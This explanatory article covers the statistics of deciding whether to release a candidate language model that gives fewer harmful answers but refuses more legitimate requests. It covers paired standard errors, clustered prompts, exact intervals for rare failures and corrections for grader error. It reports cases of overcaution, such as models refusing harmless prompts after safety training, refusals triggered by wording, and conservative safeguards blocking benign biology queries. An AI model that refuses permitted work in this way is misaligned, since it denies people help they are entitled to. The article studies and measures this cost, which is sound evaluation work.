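# Deciding whether to release a safer but more refusing AI model when both effects are measured with noise

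## What the release decision compares

Companies that run large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, regularly replace them with newer versions and must decide each time whether the new version is fit to take over. They consider, among other things, how often the model gives help that facilitates harm and how often it refuses legitimate requests. A new version sometimes does better on one and worse on the other. Anthropic, the company behind Claude, reported that on cybersecurity tests in the programming tool Claude Code, its model Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than its predecessor, Sonnet 4.6, but also refused more legitimate ones. Whether a trade like this is worth making depends on the size of both effects, which the developer can only estimate roughly from a limited number of test prompts and from graders who sometimes err.

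### Checkpoints and safety training

Training changes a model's internal numbers gradually, and the developer saves copies along the way. Each saved copy, called a checkpoint, is a complete model that could in principle be released to users. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 uses the word "snapshots" instead. The candidate is the checkpoint the developer is considering for release, and the incumbent is the model it would replace.

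In safety training, which usually comes late in the run, the developer shows the model harmful requests paired with refusals, or rewards it for declining. The model generalises from these examples, but it can pick up the wrong feature. "How do I blow up a house?" and "How do I blow up a balloon?" share most of their words, and a model that has learned to react to those words will refuse both. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) traced part of this effect to the stock apology that opens most refusals in training data. They fine-tuned small open models on 1,024 ordinary instructions and 256 safety examples, varying only the form of the refusal. When the refusals opened with a stock phrase followed by a reason, Llama-3.1-8B answered only 39% of the safe prompts in XSTest, a test of harmless questions that sound dangerous. When they gave the reason alone, it answered 71%. Kim and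 Kim describe safety as comparable, but on one of their two harmful sets the model trained on reasons alone complied with 6% of requests, compared with 2% for the model trained with the stock phrase.

Larger safety gains can come with larger increases in refusals of legitimate prompts. *STAR-S* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applied several training methods to the open model Qwen3-14B and tested the resulting models against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. One method, RealSafe-R1, raised the share of harmless responses from 20.83% to 86.17% and the share of refused legitimate prompts from 6.03% to 23.26%. The paper's own method reached 94.15% on the jailbreaks while refusing about 14% of the legitimate prompts. The increase in refusals therefore depends on the training method, and a developer who dislikes a candidate's refusals can sometimes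 train a better one. The release decision, however, compares only the checkpoints that exist when it is made.

### Two sets of prompts, two rates

Harmful requests and legitimate requests test for different failures, so a developer needs both. A model that refuses every prompt would get a perfect score on the harmful requests. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* acknowledges that "a model can be safe if it refuses everything". That model would fail on the legitimate requests, since it refuses those too. A model that complies with everything would look perfect on the legitimate requests but fail on the harmful ones.

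The legitimate requests also have to be close in subject to the harmful ones. Hardly any model refuses a question about boiling rice, so a set of such questions would show almost no refusals from the incumbent or the candidate and would miss the unnecessary refusals that safety training causes. Anthropic's legitimate requests are on sensitive subjects but appropriate to answer, and they cover the same 16 policy areas and seven languages as its harmful set.

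Two rates follow. The harmful-response rate is the share of harmful test requests to which the model gives an answer that facilitates the harm. Some developers, Anthropic among them, report its complement, the harmless response rate, so that 94% harmless is the same result as 6% harmful. The over-refusal rate is the share of legitimate test requests that the model refuses. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, write both as conditional probabilities:

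- harmful-response rate = P(unsafe answer | harmful request)
- over-refusal rate = P(refusal | legitimate request)

The two rates have different denominators, harmful requests for one and legitimate requests for the other, so neither measures how often each kind of request occurs in practice.

Al Hasan and Biswas measured how often 21 open-weight models (models whose internal numbers anyone can download) refused legitimate prompts and how often they complied with harmful ones, and found almost no correlation between the two rates (r = −0.032). Airavata, an Indian model, refused 40.70% of the legitimate prompts and still complied with 11.70% of the harmful ones. Qwen-2.5-7B refused 0.80% of the legitimate prompts and complied with 0.16% of the harmful ones. A developer therefore can't infer one rate from the other and must measure both for every candidate. This doesn't contradict the training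 experiments. The 21 models come from different laboratories with different data and methods, so we can learn little from comparing them about what happens when one developer makes one model more cautious.

A release decision compares two changes, both measured in percentage points. The harm change is the candidate's harmful-response rate minus the incumbent's, and the refusal change is the candidate's over-refusal rate minus the incumbent's. A negative number is an improvement in both cases. Anthropic's figures for Fable 5.1 provide an example, although they compare one model in two settings instead of two checkpoints. Without a system prompt (the standing instructions that a developer puts before every conversation), the model gave harmful responses to 5.33% of harmful requests and refused 0% of legitimate ones. With the claude.ai website's system prompt, the rates were 0.47% and 0.34%.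 Adding the prompt therefore produced a harm change of −4.86 points and a refusal change of +0.34 points.

Some refusals that users meet come from outside the model. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, it added safeguards that pass queries on certain topics to a less capable model. Anthropic acknowledged in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that it had tuned these safeguards conservatively and that they would catch some harmless requests. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that by August the company had cut the biology blocks by about 85% to reduce such false alarms. Separate safeguards involve the same kind of trade-off, but a developer can retune them without replacing the model. The two rates of a checkpoint describe the behaviour of the model itself.

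### Harmless answers that are not refusals

A response to a harmful request can fall between refusal and full compliance. OpenAI's safety training used to teach models to do one or the other, and Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) show how badly this can work in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, the research paper on its replacement. They asked o3, an OpenAI model trained the old way, for the current, battery and wiring needed to ignite a firework composition from 25 metres away. o3 gave a complete answer with figures when the request used neutral technical wording. It replied "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that" when a request for the same information began "Tell me how to light a pyrogen at a distance." The model's response depended on the asker's apparent intent, but the wording reveals very little about actual intent.

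Safe completion, the method that OpenAI introduced with GPT-5 in August 2025, judges the answer instead. The model learns three modes of response: a direct answer where there is no material risk, high-level guidance without operational detail where the subject is restricted, and a refusal that offers alternatives where no part of the request is safe to fulfil. In the reinforcement-learning stage, one grading model scores each response for safety, s, and another scores it for helpfulness, h, both between 0 and 1. The reward is the product:

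r = h · s

A clearly unsafe answer has s = 0 and gets no reward, however useful it is. A bare apology is safe but gets little reward because its h is low. A detailed answer near the boundary between safe and unsafe, with, say, h = 0.9 and s = 0.5, gets 0.45, while a cautious partial answer with h = 0.6 and s = 1 gets 0.6. On the fireworks question, GPT-5 withheld the figures, pointed to the relevant safety standards and offered to draft a checklist for suppliers.

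Yuan and colleagues trained two models that differed only in the style of safety training. The safe-completion model was safer on requests of unclear intent and about equally safe on the rest. Its safe responses to malicious requests were also more helpful than the other model's, by an average of more than a point on a four-point scale. OpenAI wrote the policy, trained the models and built the automatic grader, so these results alone would leave room for doubt, but outside reviewers who never saw the policy also rated the two models about equally safe (0.90 against 0.87). They found the safe-completion model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the other model more helpful in 30%. The rate of harmful responses can therefore stay level or fall even when a model gives fewer flat refusals.

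A response can also refuse a request and still do harm. Anthropic found that Fable 5.1 sometimes declined the explicit request but then gave related details. In one test, it would not name an injection dose but gave specifics on how to inject more safely. Anthropic used deliberately strict grading and flagged many such responses as harmful.

Anyone who counts refusals as yes or no has to decide how to classify partial help. Yuan and colleagues avoid the problem with a four-point scale, on which a hard refusal scores 1, a partial answer 3 and a full answer 4. Wu and colleagues instruct their grader to count partial refusals as refusals. *Light Alignment Improves LLM Safety via Model Self-Reflection with a Single Neuron* (2026) uses two measures with opposite conventions, one that counts safe partial compliance as a success and one that counts partial rejection as an error.

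The choice can swamp the effect under study. *UpSafe°C* (2025) gives the full breakdown for one model before and after two kinds of safety training, on harmless prompts chosen to be hard:

| Version | Full answer | Partial refusal | Full refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 71.57% | 2.20% | 26.23% |
| Ordinary safety fine-tuning | 59.13% | 0.98% | 39.88% |
| UpSafe°C method | 60.19% | 9.70% | 30.11% |

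If partial refusals count as refusals, the two trained versions refuse at nearly the same rate, 40.9% and 39.8%. If they don't, the rates differ by almost ten points. The refusal change from the original model to the UpSafe°C version is +11.4 points under one convention and +3.9 under the other, even though the responses are identical. Leading models also give partial help. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) put questions about protein design to such models and found that nine of 18 gave hedged but real help on the riskiest tier, which a yes-or-no count cannot capture. A developer can defend either convention, but it has to choose one before seeing the results and grade both models by it.

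### Estimates, bounds and three outcomes

A rate from a test set is an estimate, because another 2,000 prompts from the same source would give somewhat different counts even if neither model had changed. A confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range, computed by a method that captures the true value in a stated share of many repeated measurements, usually 95%. That percentage describes the method, and the developer cannot tell whether any single interval contains the true value.

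A release rule often depends on only one end of the range of plausible values. A developer worried that refusals have risen too far needs to know how large the true rise could plausibly be. A one-sided bound gives a single upper or lower limit on the true value at a stated confidence level. For example, an upper bound of +2 points on the change in refusal rate, at 95% confidence, comes from a method that sets the limit below the true change in at most 5% of repetitions.

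Because the evidence can be weak, a release rule needs three outcomes. "Release" means the evidence meets the standard the developer set in advance, "hold" means the evidence against the candidate is strong enough to reject it, and "undecided" means the evidence supports neither. The incumbent stays in service after a hold or an undecided result, but a hold calls for more training and an undecided result calls for more measurement. Waiting can also be risky, because if the candidate really is safer, users are left with the model that gives more harmful answers for longer.

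### An invented example

Suppose a developer runs both models on the same 2,000 harmful and 2,000 legitimate prompts. The counts below are invented, and for now we assume the grader's labels are correct.

| | Harmful prompts: harmful answer | Legitimate prompts: refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Both models | 60 | 46 |
| Incumbent only | 60 | 14 |
| Candidate only | 20 | 30 |
| Neither model | 1,860 | 1,910 |
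| Incumbent's rate | 120 of 2,000 = 6.0% | 60 of 2,000 = 3.0% |
| Candidate's rate | 80 of 2,000 = 4.0% | 76 of 2,000 = 3.8% |
| Change | −2.0 points | +0.8 points |

Someone in favour of release could say that safety improved by a third, because harmful answers fell from 120 to 80. An opponent could reply that refusals rose by about 27%, from 60 to 76. Both would be right about the counts, but neither would have given a reason to release the model or hold it back.

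One problem with relative changes is that their size depends on which side of the rate one describes. The share of harmless responses rose from 94% to 96%, a relative gain of about 2%, while the share of harmful responses fell from 6% to 4%, a relative drop of a third. Similarly, the share of legitimate requests that got an answer fell from 97.0% to 96.2%, a relative loss of about 0.8%, while the unanswered share rose from 3.0% to 3.8%, a relative increase of about 27%.

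Relative changes also do not show how much evidence lies behind them. If the incumbent had refused four prompts and the candidate five, refusals would also have risen by a quarter, but because of a single prompt. Here the rise rests on 44 legitimate prompts that only one of the models refused, 30 by the candidate and 14 by the incumbent. The intervals are needed to judge how easily chance could produce such a split.

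The comparison also depends on the mix of requests in real use, which the test does not reflect because the developer made the two sets equal in size for convenience. If both changes carried over exactly from the test to real use, and users sent one legitimate request of this sensitive kind for every harmful one, the candidate would add two needless refusals for every five harmful answers it prevented. If users sent a hundred legitimate requests for every harmful one, it would add 200 needless refusals for every five harmful answers prevented.

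Even when the mix is known, someone has to judge how bad a needless refusal is compared with a harmful answer. A developer can set a margin, which is the largest worsening it will accept, or an exchange rate, which is the number of needless refusals it considers as bad as one harmful answer. Neither can be derived from the counts. Counting also gives every harmful answer the same weight. The net fall of 40 combines 60 prompts that the candidate fixed with 20 on which only the candidate fails. The harm change would be −2.0 points even if those 20 concerned weapons and the 60 concerned crude jokes.

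## Measuring the two changes and their sampling error

The developer in the invented example has tested 4,000 prompts, but it wants to know how the two models differ on such requests in general. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the test prompts as a random sample from a much larger population and estimates how much the result would change with a different sample. A lot of later work on language models builds on this approach. Testing two models on the same prompts resembles measuring the same patients before and after a treatment, and the statistician Quinn McNemar had already published a test for this kind of paired data in 1947.

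### The standard error of one rate

Score each harmful prompt 1 if the model gives a harmful answer and 0 if it doesn't. If the true rate is p, a single score has a variance (the average squared distance from the mean) of p(1 − p). Averaging n independent scores divides the variance by n. The square root of the result is the standard error, which is roughly the typical distance between the measured rate and the true one:

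SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

The standard error of the incumbent's harmful-response rate is √(0.06 × 0.94 / 2,000), or 0.53 percentage points. With enough prompts, the measured rate varies from draw to draw in an approximately normal (bell-shaped) distribution, so the measured rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors gives a 95% confidence interval. For the harmful-response rate, the intervals are 5.0% to 7.0% for the incumbent and 3.1% to 4.9% for the candidate. For the over-refusal rate, they are 2.3% to 3.7% for the incumbent and 3.0% to 4.6% for the candidate.

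The release decision depends on the change in refusals, which has its own standard error. The overlap between the two refusal intervals therefore doesn't mean that the test found no real change.

### The standard error of a change

If the developer had tested each model on a separate set of prompts, the two measurements would be independent and their variances would add:

SE (unpaired) = √(SE₁² + SE₂²)

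For the harm change this gives 0.69 points and an interval of −3.35 to −0.65. But both models answered the same prompts, so the developer can do better by scoring each prompt on the difference between them. The difference is −1 if only the incumbent fails, +1 if only the candidate fails, and 0 if both or neither do. Let b be the number of prompts on which only the incumbent fails and c the number on which only the candidate fails. The average difference is (c − b)/n, which is the change itself. The average squared difference is (b + c)/n, since −1 and +1 both square to 1. The variance is the average square minus the square of the average, and dividing it by n and taking the root gives:

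SE (paired) = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

For harm, b is 60 and c is 20, so the standard error is √(80 − 0.8) / 2,000, or 0.445 percentage points. For refusals, b is 14 and c is 30, so the standard error is √(44 − 0.128) / 2,000, or 0.331 percentage points.

| In percentage points | Harm change | Refusal change |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate | −2.0 | +0.8 |
| Unpaired standard error | 0.69 | 0.57 |
| Unpaired 95% interval | −3.35 to −0.65 | −0.32 to +1.92 |
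| Paired standard error | 0.445 | 0.331 |
| Paired 95% interval | −2.87 to −1.13 | +0.15 to +1.45 |

The pairing matters most for refusals. The unpaired interval includes zero, so refusals may not have risen at all, while the paired interval lies wholly above zero. The paired interval is still wide, running from a rise too small to notice to one of almost half the incumbent's 3.0% rate.

Pairing helps because the two models tend to fail on the same prompts. If their harmful answers were unrelated, we would expect both to fail on about five prompts (6% of 4% of 2,000), but in the example both fail on 60. An unusually hard draw of prompts raises both rates, and the shared increase cancels when we subtract. With separate prompt sets, the developer would need about 2.4 times as many harmful prompts for each model, and three times as many legitimate ones, to get the same precision. The gain varies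 with how much the models' results overlap. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) compares models with compressed versions of themselves. Typically, about half the answers are right and only a tenth of the scores change, in which case ignoring the pairing makes the standard error about 2.2 times too large.

The paired calculation requires both models' results on each prompt. Outsiders who see only the two published rates have to use the unpaired formula, so they may find no clear change where the developer can see one.

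The prompts on which the models agree hardly affect the paired standard error, and Kübler and colleagues recommend removing prompts that are unlikely to produce a disagreement. Their method cuts one large benchmark almost in half while keeping most of the informative questions. This saves money if the developer only wants to know whether a model got worse. But a release decision also depends on how many points worse it got, and removing prompts would inflate that number, because the same net difference of 40 harmful answers would be divided by a smaller total.

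### Noise from the prompts and noise from the answers

A language model usually chooses each word partly at random, so it can refuse a prompt on one run and answer it on the next. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) ran 876 harmful prompts through four open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters, 20 times each, varying the random seed and the temperature (which controls how random the word choice is). Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the prompts received more than one of the three labels (refusal, partial answer and full compliance) across the 20 runs. Some of these flips were only between refusal and partial answer.

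The sampling error therefore has two sources, the choice of prompts and the randomness of the answers. Suppose the developer collects K answers to each prompt and uses the average as that prompt's score. Miller splits the variance of the measured rate like this:

variance = (V_prompts + V_answers / K) / n

V_prompts measures how much the model's chance of failing differs from prompt to prompt, and V_answers measures how much its answers to the same prompt vary, on average. Sampling more answers per prompt reduces only the second term.

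Two imaginary models show how much this can matter. Model A gives harmful answers to the same 6% of prompts every time. Model B gives harmful answers half the time on 12% of prompts and never on the rest. Both have a true rate of 6%, and with one answer per prompt on 2,000 prompts, both have a standard error of 0.53 percentage points. With ten answers per prompt, A's standard error is still 0.53 because its answers never vary. B's falls to 0.38, but getting it below 0.36 would require new prompts, however many answers are sampled for each existing one.

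If the developer ran model B twice and compared the runs, it would expect 120 prompts on which only one run gave a harmful answer, about 60 in each direction. So the 80 harmful prompts on which the candidate and incumbent differ do not show that training changed the behaviour on each of those prompts. The evidence for a change is that those 80 prompts split 60 to 20 instead of about evenly.

The paired standard errors of 0.445 and 0.331 already include the noise from the choice of questions and from the randomness of the answers, because every answer in the test was a random draw. A developer can therefore get a valid interval without repeating answers, but repeating them would narrow it, by an amount that depends on how much of the noise comes from the answers. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) measured both sources for more than a hundred thousand pairs of models. In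 paired comparisons, the answers usually contributed more noise than the questions, since the same questions tend to be hard for similar models and the noise from the questions largely cancels. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, the standard error of a typical difference was about 6 points unpaired, 4 points paired, and 1 to 2 points when paired and averaged over many answers. For two training runs that began from the same checkpoint, the noise from the questions was about a sixth of the noise from the answers.

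Two checkpoints of one model are also close relatives, which suggests that averaging repeated answers could help a release decision a great deal. But all of Wang's data come from tests of correctness, and refusals may vary less. Most of Larsen's prompts got the same label in all 20 runs, and repeating a prompt that the model always refuses adds no information. A low temperature also reduces the benefit of averaging. On one of Wang's coding tests, the choice of questions was the larger source of noise at a temperature of 0.2, while the randomness of the answers was larger at 0.8. A developer could check whether averaging would help much by collecting a few repeated answers to its own prompts.

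At the same running cost, new prompts are always at least as good as repeats, because a larger n shrinks both terms of the formula. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) compared ways of spending a fixed budget on a multiple-choice test. Asking every question three times gave errors 1.6 to 2.4 times as large as those from a plan that spent most of the calls on new questions first. Repeats make sense when good new prompts are scarce, as they may be for harmful requests that experts have to write and check.

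A developer that collects five answers to each of 2,000 prompts should average the answers to each prompt, then compute the standard error across the 2,000 averages. Treating the answers as 10,000 independent observations would shrink the standard error by a factor of 2.2, even for model A, where the repeats add no information.

Taking a majority vote over the answers can hide harmful ones. Larsen found that a single answer matched the majority label of all 20 runs 92.4% of the time, and recommends at least three answers per prompt. But if a model gives a harmful answer to some prompt 30% of the time, the majority label is "harmless", while the average is 30%, the share of users sending that prompt who get a harmful answer. The majority vote is more stable because it measures whether most answers are harmful instead of how often they are. Mismatches in opposite directions also largely cancel,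 so the 7.6% of answers that differ from the majority label does not mean that a single run gets the overall rate wrong by 7.6 points.

Lowering the temperature to make the answers repeatable has a similar drawback. Miller advises against it unless the developer wants to study the model at that temperature, because it changes the model's behaviour and can turn noise that averaging repeated answers would remove into variance between questions, which that averaging can't remove. At temperature zero, the model always picks its most likely next word. On a true-or-false question, a model that gives the right answer a 51% probability would then always be right, and at 49% it would always be wrong. In Miller's example, this triples the variance between questions, from 1/12 to 1/4.

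Temperature zero doesn't make the answers fully repeatable. Computers round numbers as they calculate, and the rounding depends on the hardware and on which other requests the server is processing at the same time. A tiny rounding difference can change one word, which then affects the rest of the answer. Larsen still saw 9.5% of prompts flip at temperature zero. In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026), identical reruns at this setting changed 1.0% to 4.3% of the verdicts, but the changes nearly cancelled and moved the paper's main measure of harm by only 0.01 to 0.06.

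Some developers and benchmarks make the opposite mistake of rerunning the same prompts several times and reporting the spread between runs as the error, which leaves out the effect of which prompts were chosen. Messing urges readers to treat such intervals as lower bounds on the uncertainty. He reanalysed Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of 89 computer tasks. The published intervals, based on reruns, separated four of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models. Once he allowed for the choice of tasks and the software that connects the model to them, the intervals overlapped for all 16 pairs.

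Intervals that reflect only the variation between reruns are correct for the model's performance on exactly these prompts. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes accuracy on a fixed benchmark from accuracy on the wider population of questions. A release decision concerns the wider population, because users will not send the developer's test prompts.

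A developer can check its whole procedure by comparing a model with itself. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, took two independent samples from each of 40 model configurations, so the true difference within each pair was zero. On a set of questions about self-interest, the two samples typically differed by about 3 points, and the 95% interval wrongly excluded zero in two of the 40 cases, as expected at a 5% error rate. If a developer repeatedly compared the incumbent with itself and the intervals excluded zero much more often than that, they would be too narrow.

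### Prompts that come in groups

The formulas so far assume that each prompt is an independent draw. Test sets often break this assumption, because an author writes one request and then adds paraphrases or translations. If a model refuses a question about medication doses in English, it will probably refuse the German version too, so the second result adds little information.

The remedy is a clustered standard error. A cluster is a group of related prompts, and the developer treats the clusters, instead of the prompts, as the independent draws. For a paired comparison, let dᵢ be the difference on prompt i and d̄ the average difference. The calculation adds up the deviations within each cluster before squaring:

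SE (clustered) = √( Σ over clusters of (Σ within the cluster of (dᵢ − d̄))² ) / n

If the candidate refuses all five translations of a request that the incumbent answers, the ordinary formula squares each of the five differences separately, which adds about 5 to the sum under the square root. The clustered formula adds the differences together before squaring, which adds about 25. If the differences within a cluster have opposite signs, they cancel before the squaring, and the clustered error can be smaller than the ordinary one.

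Miller computed clustered and ordinary standard errors for Anthropic models on three tests. The clustered standard error was 1.9 times the ordinary one on MGSM, which has 250 school mathematics problems, each in ten languages. It was three times the ordinary one on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, but only 10% larger on RACE-H, another reading test.

When all clusters have the same size m, a simpler formula gives nearly the same answer. The ordinary standard error is multiplied by √(1 + (m − 1)ρ), where ρ is the correlation between results in the same cluster. If the 2,000 prompts in our example were really 200 requests in ten versions each, and the differences between the models had a correlation of 0.3 within each request, the factor would be √3.7, or 1.92. The 2,000 prompts would give about as much precision as 540 independent ones. The interval for the harm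 change would widen to −3.68 to −0.32 and still exclude zero. The interval for the refusal change would widen to −0.45 to +2.05, so we could no longer conclude that refusals rose. A correlation of 0.06 would be enough to make the refusal interval reach zero.

Realistic values of ρ vary widely. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, found a correlation of about 0.74 between mathematics problems made from the same template, and about 0.04 between programming tasks from the same software project. At the higher correlation, the standard deviation of a score based on 100 problems was 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 templates and 9.2 points when they came from ten. The ordinary 95% intervals were equally wide in both cases, so with ten templates they contained the true score only 51% of the time.

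Clustered methods need a reasonable number of clusters. Qiu also tried resampling whole clusters from the test data, a common alternative to the formula. The resulting intervals contained the true score 85% of the time with ten templates, and 53% of the time when all the programming tasks came from two projects. With one project they never did, because a single cluster contains no information about how clusters differ. When Qiu estimated ρ from earlier evaluations and used it to widen the ordinary interval, the intervals again contained the true score between 93% and 98% of the time. A developer that tests successive checkpoints on similar prompts already has the earlier results needed to estimate ρ.

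Grouping prompts by policy area does not require this correction if the developer always includes the same number from each area, because differences between the areas then add no sampling noise. When Qiu fixed the mix of subjects and difficulty levels in a mathematics test, the ordinary intervals contained the true score 99% of the time.

The right clusters also depend on the claim. Weidener and colleagues put each of their protein-design prompts to 19 models five times and estimated that the odds of a refusal were 21 times as high for Anthropic's models as for the others. The 95% interval for that ratio was 14.6 to 30.3 with clustering by prompt and 5.7 to 77.6 with clustering by model. The second interval is wider because a claim about a company's models in general rests on a handful of models, however many prompts each answers. A release decision concerns two particular checkpoints, so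 clustering by prompt is enough.

Some choices affect every prompt in the test at once, such as the wording of the system prompt or the choice of grader. They act like a single cluster containing the whole test, so adding prompts doesn't reduce the noise they cause. Messing estimated that in his tests on safety and political ideology, the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% too small, so the corrected ones were roughly two to three times as large. He also had three language models grade pairs of chatbot answers, each with five wordings of the instructions, and used the average over all these set-ups as the target value. The 95% intervals based on one grader and one wording contained the target value less often as the data grew, because they narrowed around that one set-up's result. At 2,000 comparisons, they contained it only 78% of the time.

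We can't simply multiply the standard errors in our example by two or three, because Messing's safety figures concern the level of a score. As Kaplan argues, a bias that is the same for both models cancels when we subtract one rate from the other, but grader errors that differ between the models remain. The harm interval would reach zero only if the true standard error were 2.3 times the calculated one, while the refusal interval would reach zero at 1.23 times.

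### Rare failures

The interval of 1.96 standard errors on either side relies on the normal approximation, which is inaccurate when a test contains only a few failures. Suppose 200 of the harmful prompts concern weapons, and the candidate gives a harmful answer to none of them. The formula gives a standard error of zero and an interval from 0% to 0%, even though 200 prompts can't prove that the model never fails. With one harmful answer, the interval starts below zero, which is impossible for a rate.

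Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, argue against using the normal approximation for language-model tests with fewer than a few hundred questions. In their simulations with 100 questions, where the true success rate could lie anywhere between 0 and 1, nominal 95% intervals contained the true value 92.5% of the time. Coverage is much worse when the true rate is close to 0 or 1. If the true harmful-response rate is 1%, a test of 100 prompts has a 37% chance of producing no harmful answers, in which case the interval has zero width and misses the true rate.

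Bowyer and colleagues deliberately give no sample size at which the normal approximation becomes safe. For harmful answers and refusals, the number of failures matters more than the number of prompts. The example's two changes rest on 80 and 44 differing prompts, enough for the approximation to work well, but two or three failures in a single category are too few, even in a set of 2,000 prompts.

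Two older methods handle small counts better. The Wilson interval, from 1927, contains every true rate p for which the measured rate lies within 1.96 standard errors of p, with the standard error calculated from p instead of from the measured rate. This standard error is above zero for any p between 0 and 1, so the interval never shrinks to a single point. The exact, or Clopper-Pearson, interval, from 1934, uses the binomial distribution directly and excludes only rates at which a count as extreme as the observed one would be very unlikely.

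| Harmful answers in 200 prompts | Normal approximation | Wilson | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 1.9% | 0% to 1.8% |
| 1 | −0.5% to 1.5% | 0.1% to 2.8% | 0.0% to 2.8% |

Bowyer and colleagues prefer the Wilson interval because the exact interval is usually wider than necessary. A developer measuring a severe harm might reasonably accept the extra width to guarantee at least 95% coverage.

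If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent prompts is (1 − p)ⁿ. When a test finds no failures, the exact one-sided 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%, which is approximately 3/n. Finding no harmful answers in 200 prompts is therefore compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.5%, and finding none in 2,000 with a rate of up to about 0.15%. The same applies to refusals, so Anthropic's over-refusal rate of 0% for Fable 5.1 without a system prompt gives an upper bound on the true rate that depends on the number of prompts.

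When the two models differ on only a few prompts, a change needs a separate method. McNemar's exact test uses only the prompts on which they differ. If the models had equal true rates, each of these prompts would be equally likely to go either way. In the example, the models differ on 44 legitimate prompts, and the candidate is the one that refuses on 30 of them. If the true rates were equal, the chance of it refusing on 30 or more would be 1.1%. For harm, the chance of a split at least as favourable to the candidate as 60 to 20 would be about four in a million. The *evalci* software library for comparing test results (Chandrahas, 2026) uses the exact test when fewer than 25 prompts differ and an approximation otherwise.

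The test also can't establish much from a handful of prompts. Suppose the candidate gives harmful answers to four weapons prompts that the incumbent handled safely, and the reverse never happens. A fair coin has a 6% chance of landing heads four times in a row, so this result misses the usual 5% threshold even though every difference goes against the candidate. Five out of five would pass, at 3%. Even carefully built sets of harmful prompts have this weakness if they are small. Kaplan's 35 harmful requests could reliably detect only changes of 11 to 23 points.

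The exact test gives a probability, but a developer also needs to know how large the change could be. When no prompts differ, the paired formula cannot show this, because b and c are both zero and so is the standard error. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026) compares two ways of prompting Claude Opus 5.5 on problems that include 20 valid engineering problems. The model wrongly flagged none of these 20 under either prompt, but the 95% interval for the difference runs from −16 to +16 points.

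## Errors made by automated graders

The standard errors so far assume that every label is correct. Grading thousands of answers by hand is slow, so developers usually use a classifier or another language model, and these graders make mistakes. When OpenAI tested GPT-5.2 Instant in December 2025, the measured share of safe answers on a set of jailbreaks was 0.878, down from 0.976 for its predecessor, GPT-5.1 Instant. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) attributes some of the failures to "grader issues" and the rest to an apparent regression on requests for illicit help, without giving the proportions. Part of the fall was probably real, because the share of safe answers also fell on a separate set of difficult illicit requests, from 0.853 to 0.827.

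### How a grader distorts a rate

A grader of harmful answers can make two kinds of mistake. Its sensitivity is the share of truly harmful answers that it flags, and its specificity is the share of harmless answers that it passes. The observed rate combines the harmful answers it catches with the harmless ones it flags by mistake:

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

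Solving for the true rate gives:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for language-model graders. The denominator, known as Youden's index, is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that guesses at random.

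Suppose the grader in our example has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.98. Correcting for its errors lowers the harmful-response rate from 6% to 4.5% for the incumbent and from 4% to 2.3% for the candidate. Of the incumbent's 120 flagged answers, about 82 are harmful and 38 are false alarms, and the grader has missed another nine harmful answers. Almost half of the candidate's 80 flagged answers are false alarms.

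If the grader's false-alarm rate and miss rate are each the same for both models, the false alarms largely cancel when we subtract one model's rate from the other's, and the observed change is the true change multiplied by Youden's index. Here the index is 0.88, so the observed change of −2.0 points corresponds to a true change of −2.3. Errors common to both models therefore shrink the observed change without altering its direction. As an exception, Kaplan notes that a change occurring entirely in cases the grader cannot detect does not show up at all.

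The outcome is very different if the error rates depend on the model. The table keeps the incumbent's corrected rate at 4.5% and varies only the specificity on the candidate's answers:

| Specificity on the candidate's answers | Candidate's corrected rate | Harm change, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | 1.1% | −3.4 |
| 0.98 | 2.3% | −2.3 |
| 0.99 | 3.4% | −1.2 |
| 1.00 | 4.4% | −0.1 |

The observed counts are the same in every row. Nearly all of the apparent improvement could arise because the grader raised fewer false alarms on the candidate's answers. Specificity matters because most answers are harmless, so one extra false alarm per hundred harmless answers adds almost one percentage point to the observed rate. Sensitivity applies only to the few harmful answers, so if it were 0.80 instead of 0.90 on the candidate's answers, the corrected rate would rise only from 2.3% to 2.6%.

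Grader errors can distort the refusal change even more, because it is smaller. With the same sensitivity and specificity for detecting refusals, the observed over-refusal rates of 3.0% and 3.8% become 1.1% and 2.0%. But a more cautious model may add warnings to its answers, which a grader can mistake for refusals. If that lowered the specificity on the candidate's answers to 0.97, its corrected rate would be 0.9%, slightly below the incumbent's. Real graders can make this kind of error. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) compared GPT-4o-mini's refusal labels with human labels on 600 examples. The labels agreed on 92.5% of the examples, and GPT-4o-mini wrongly reported refusals more often than it missed them.

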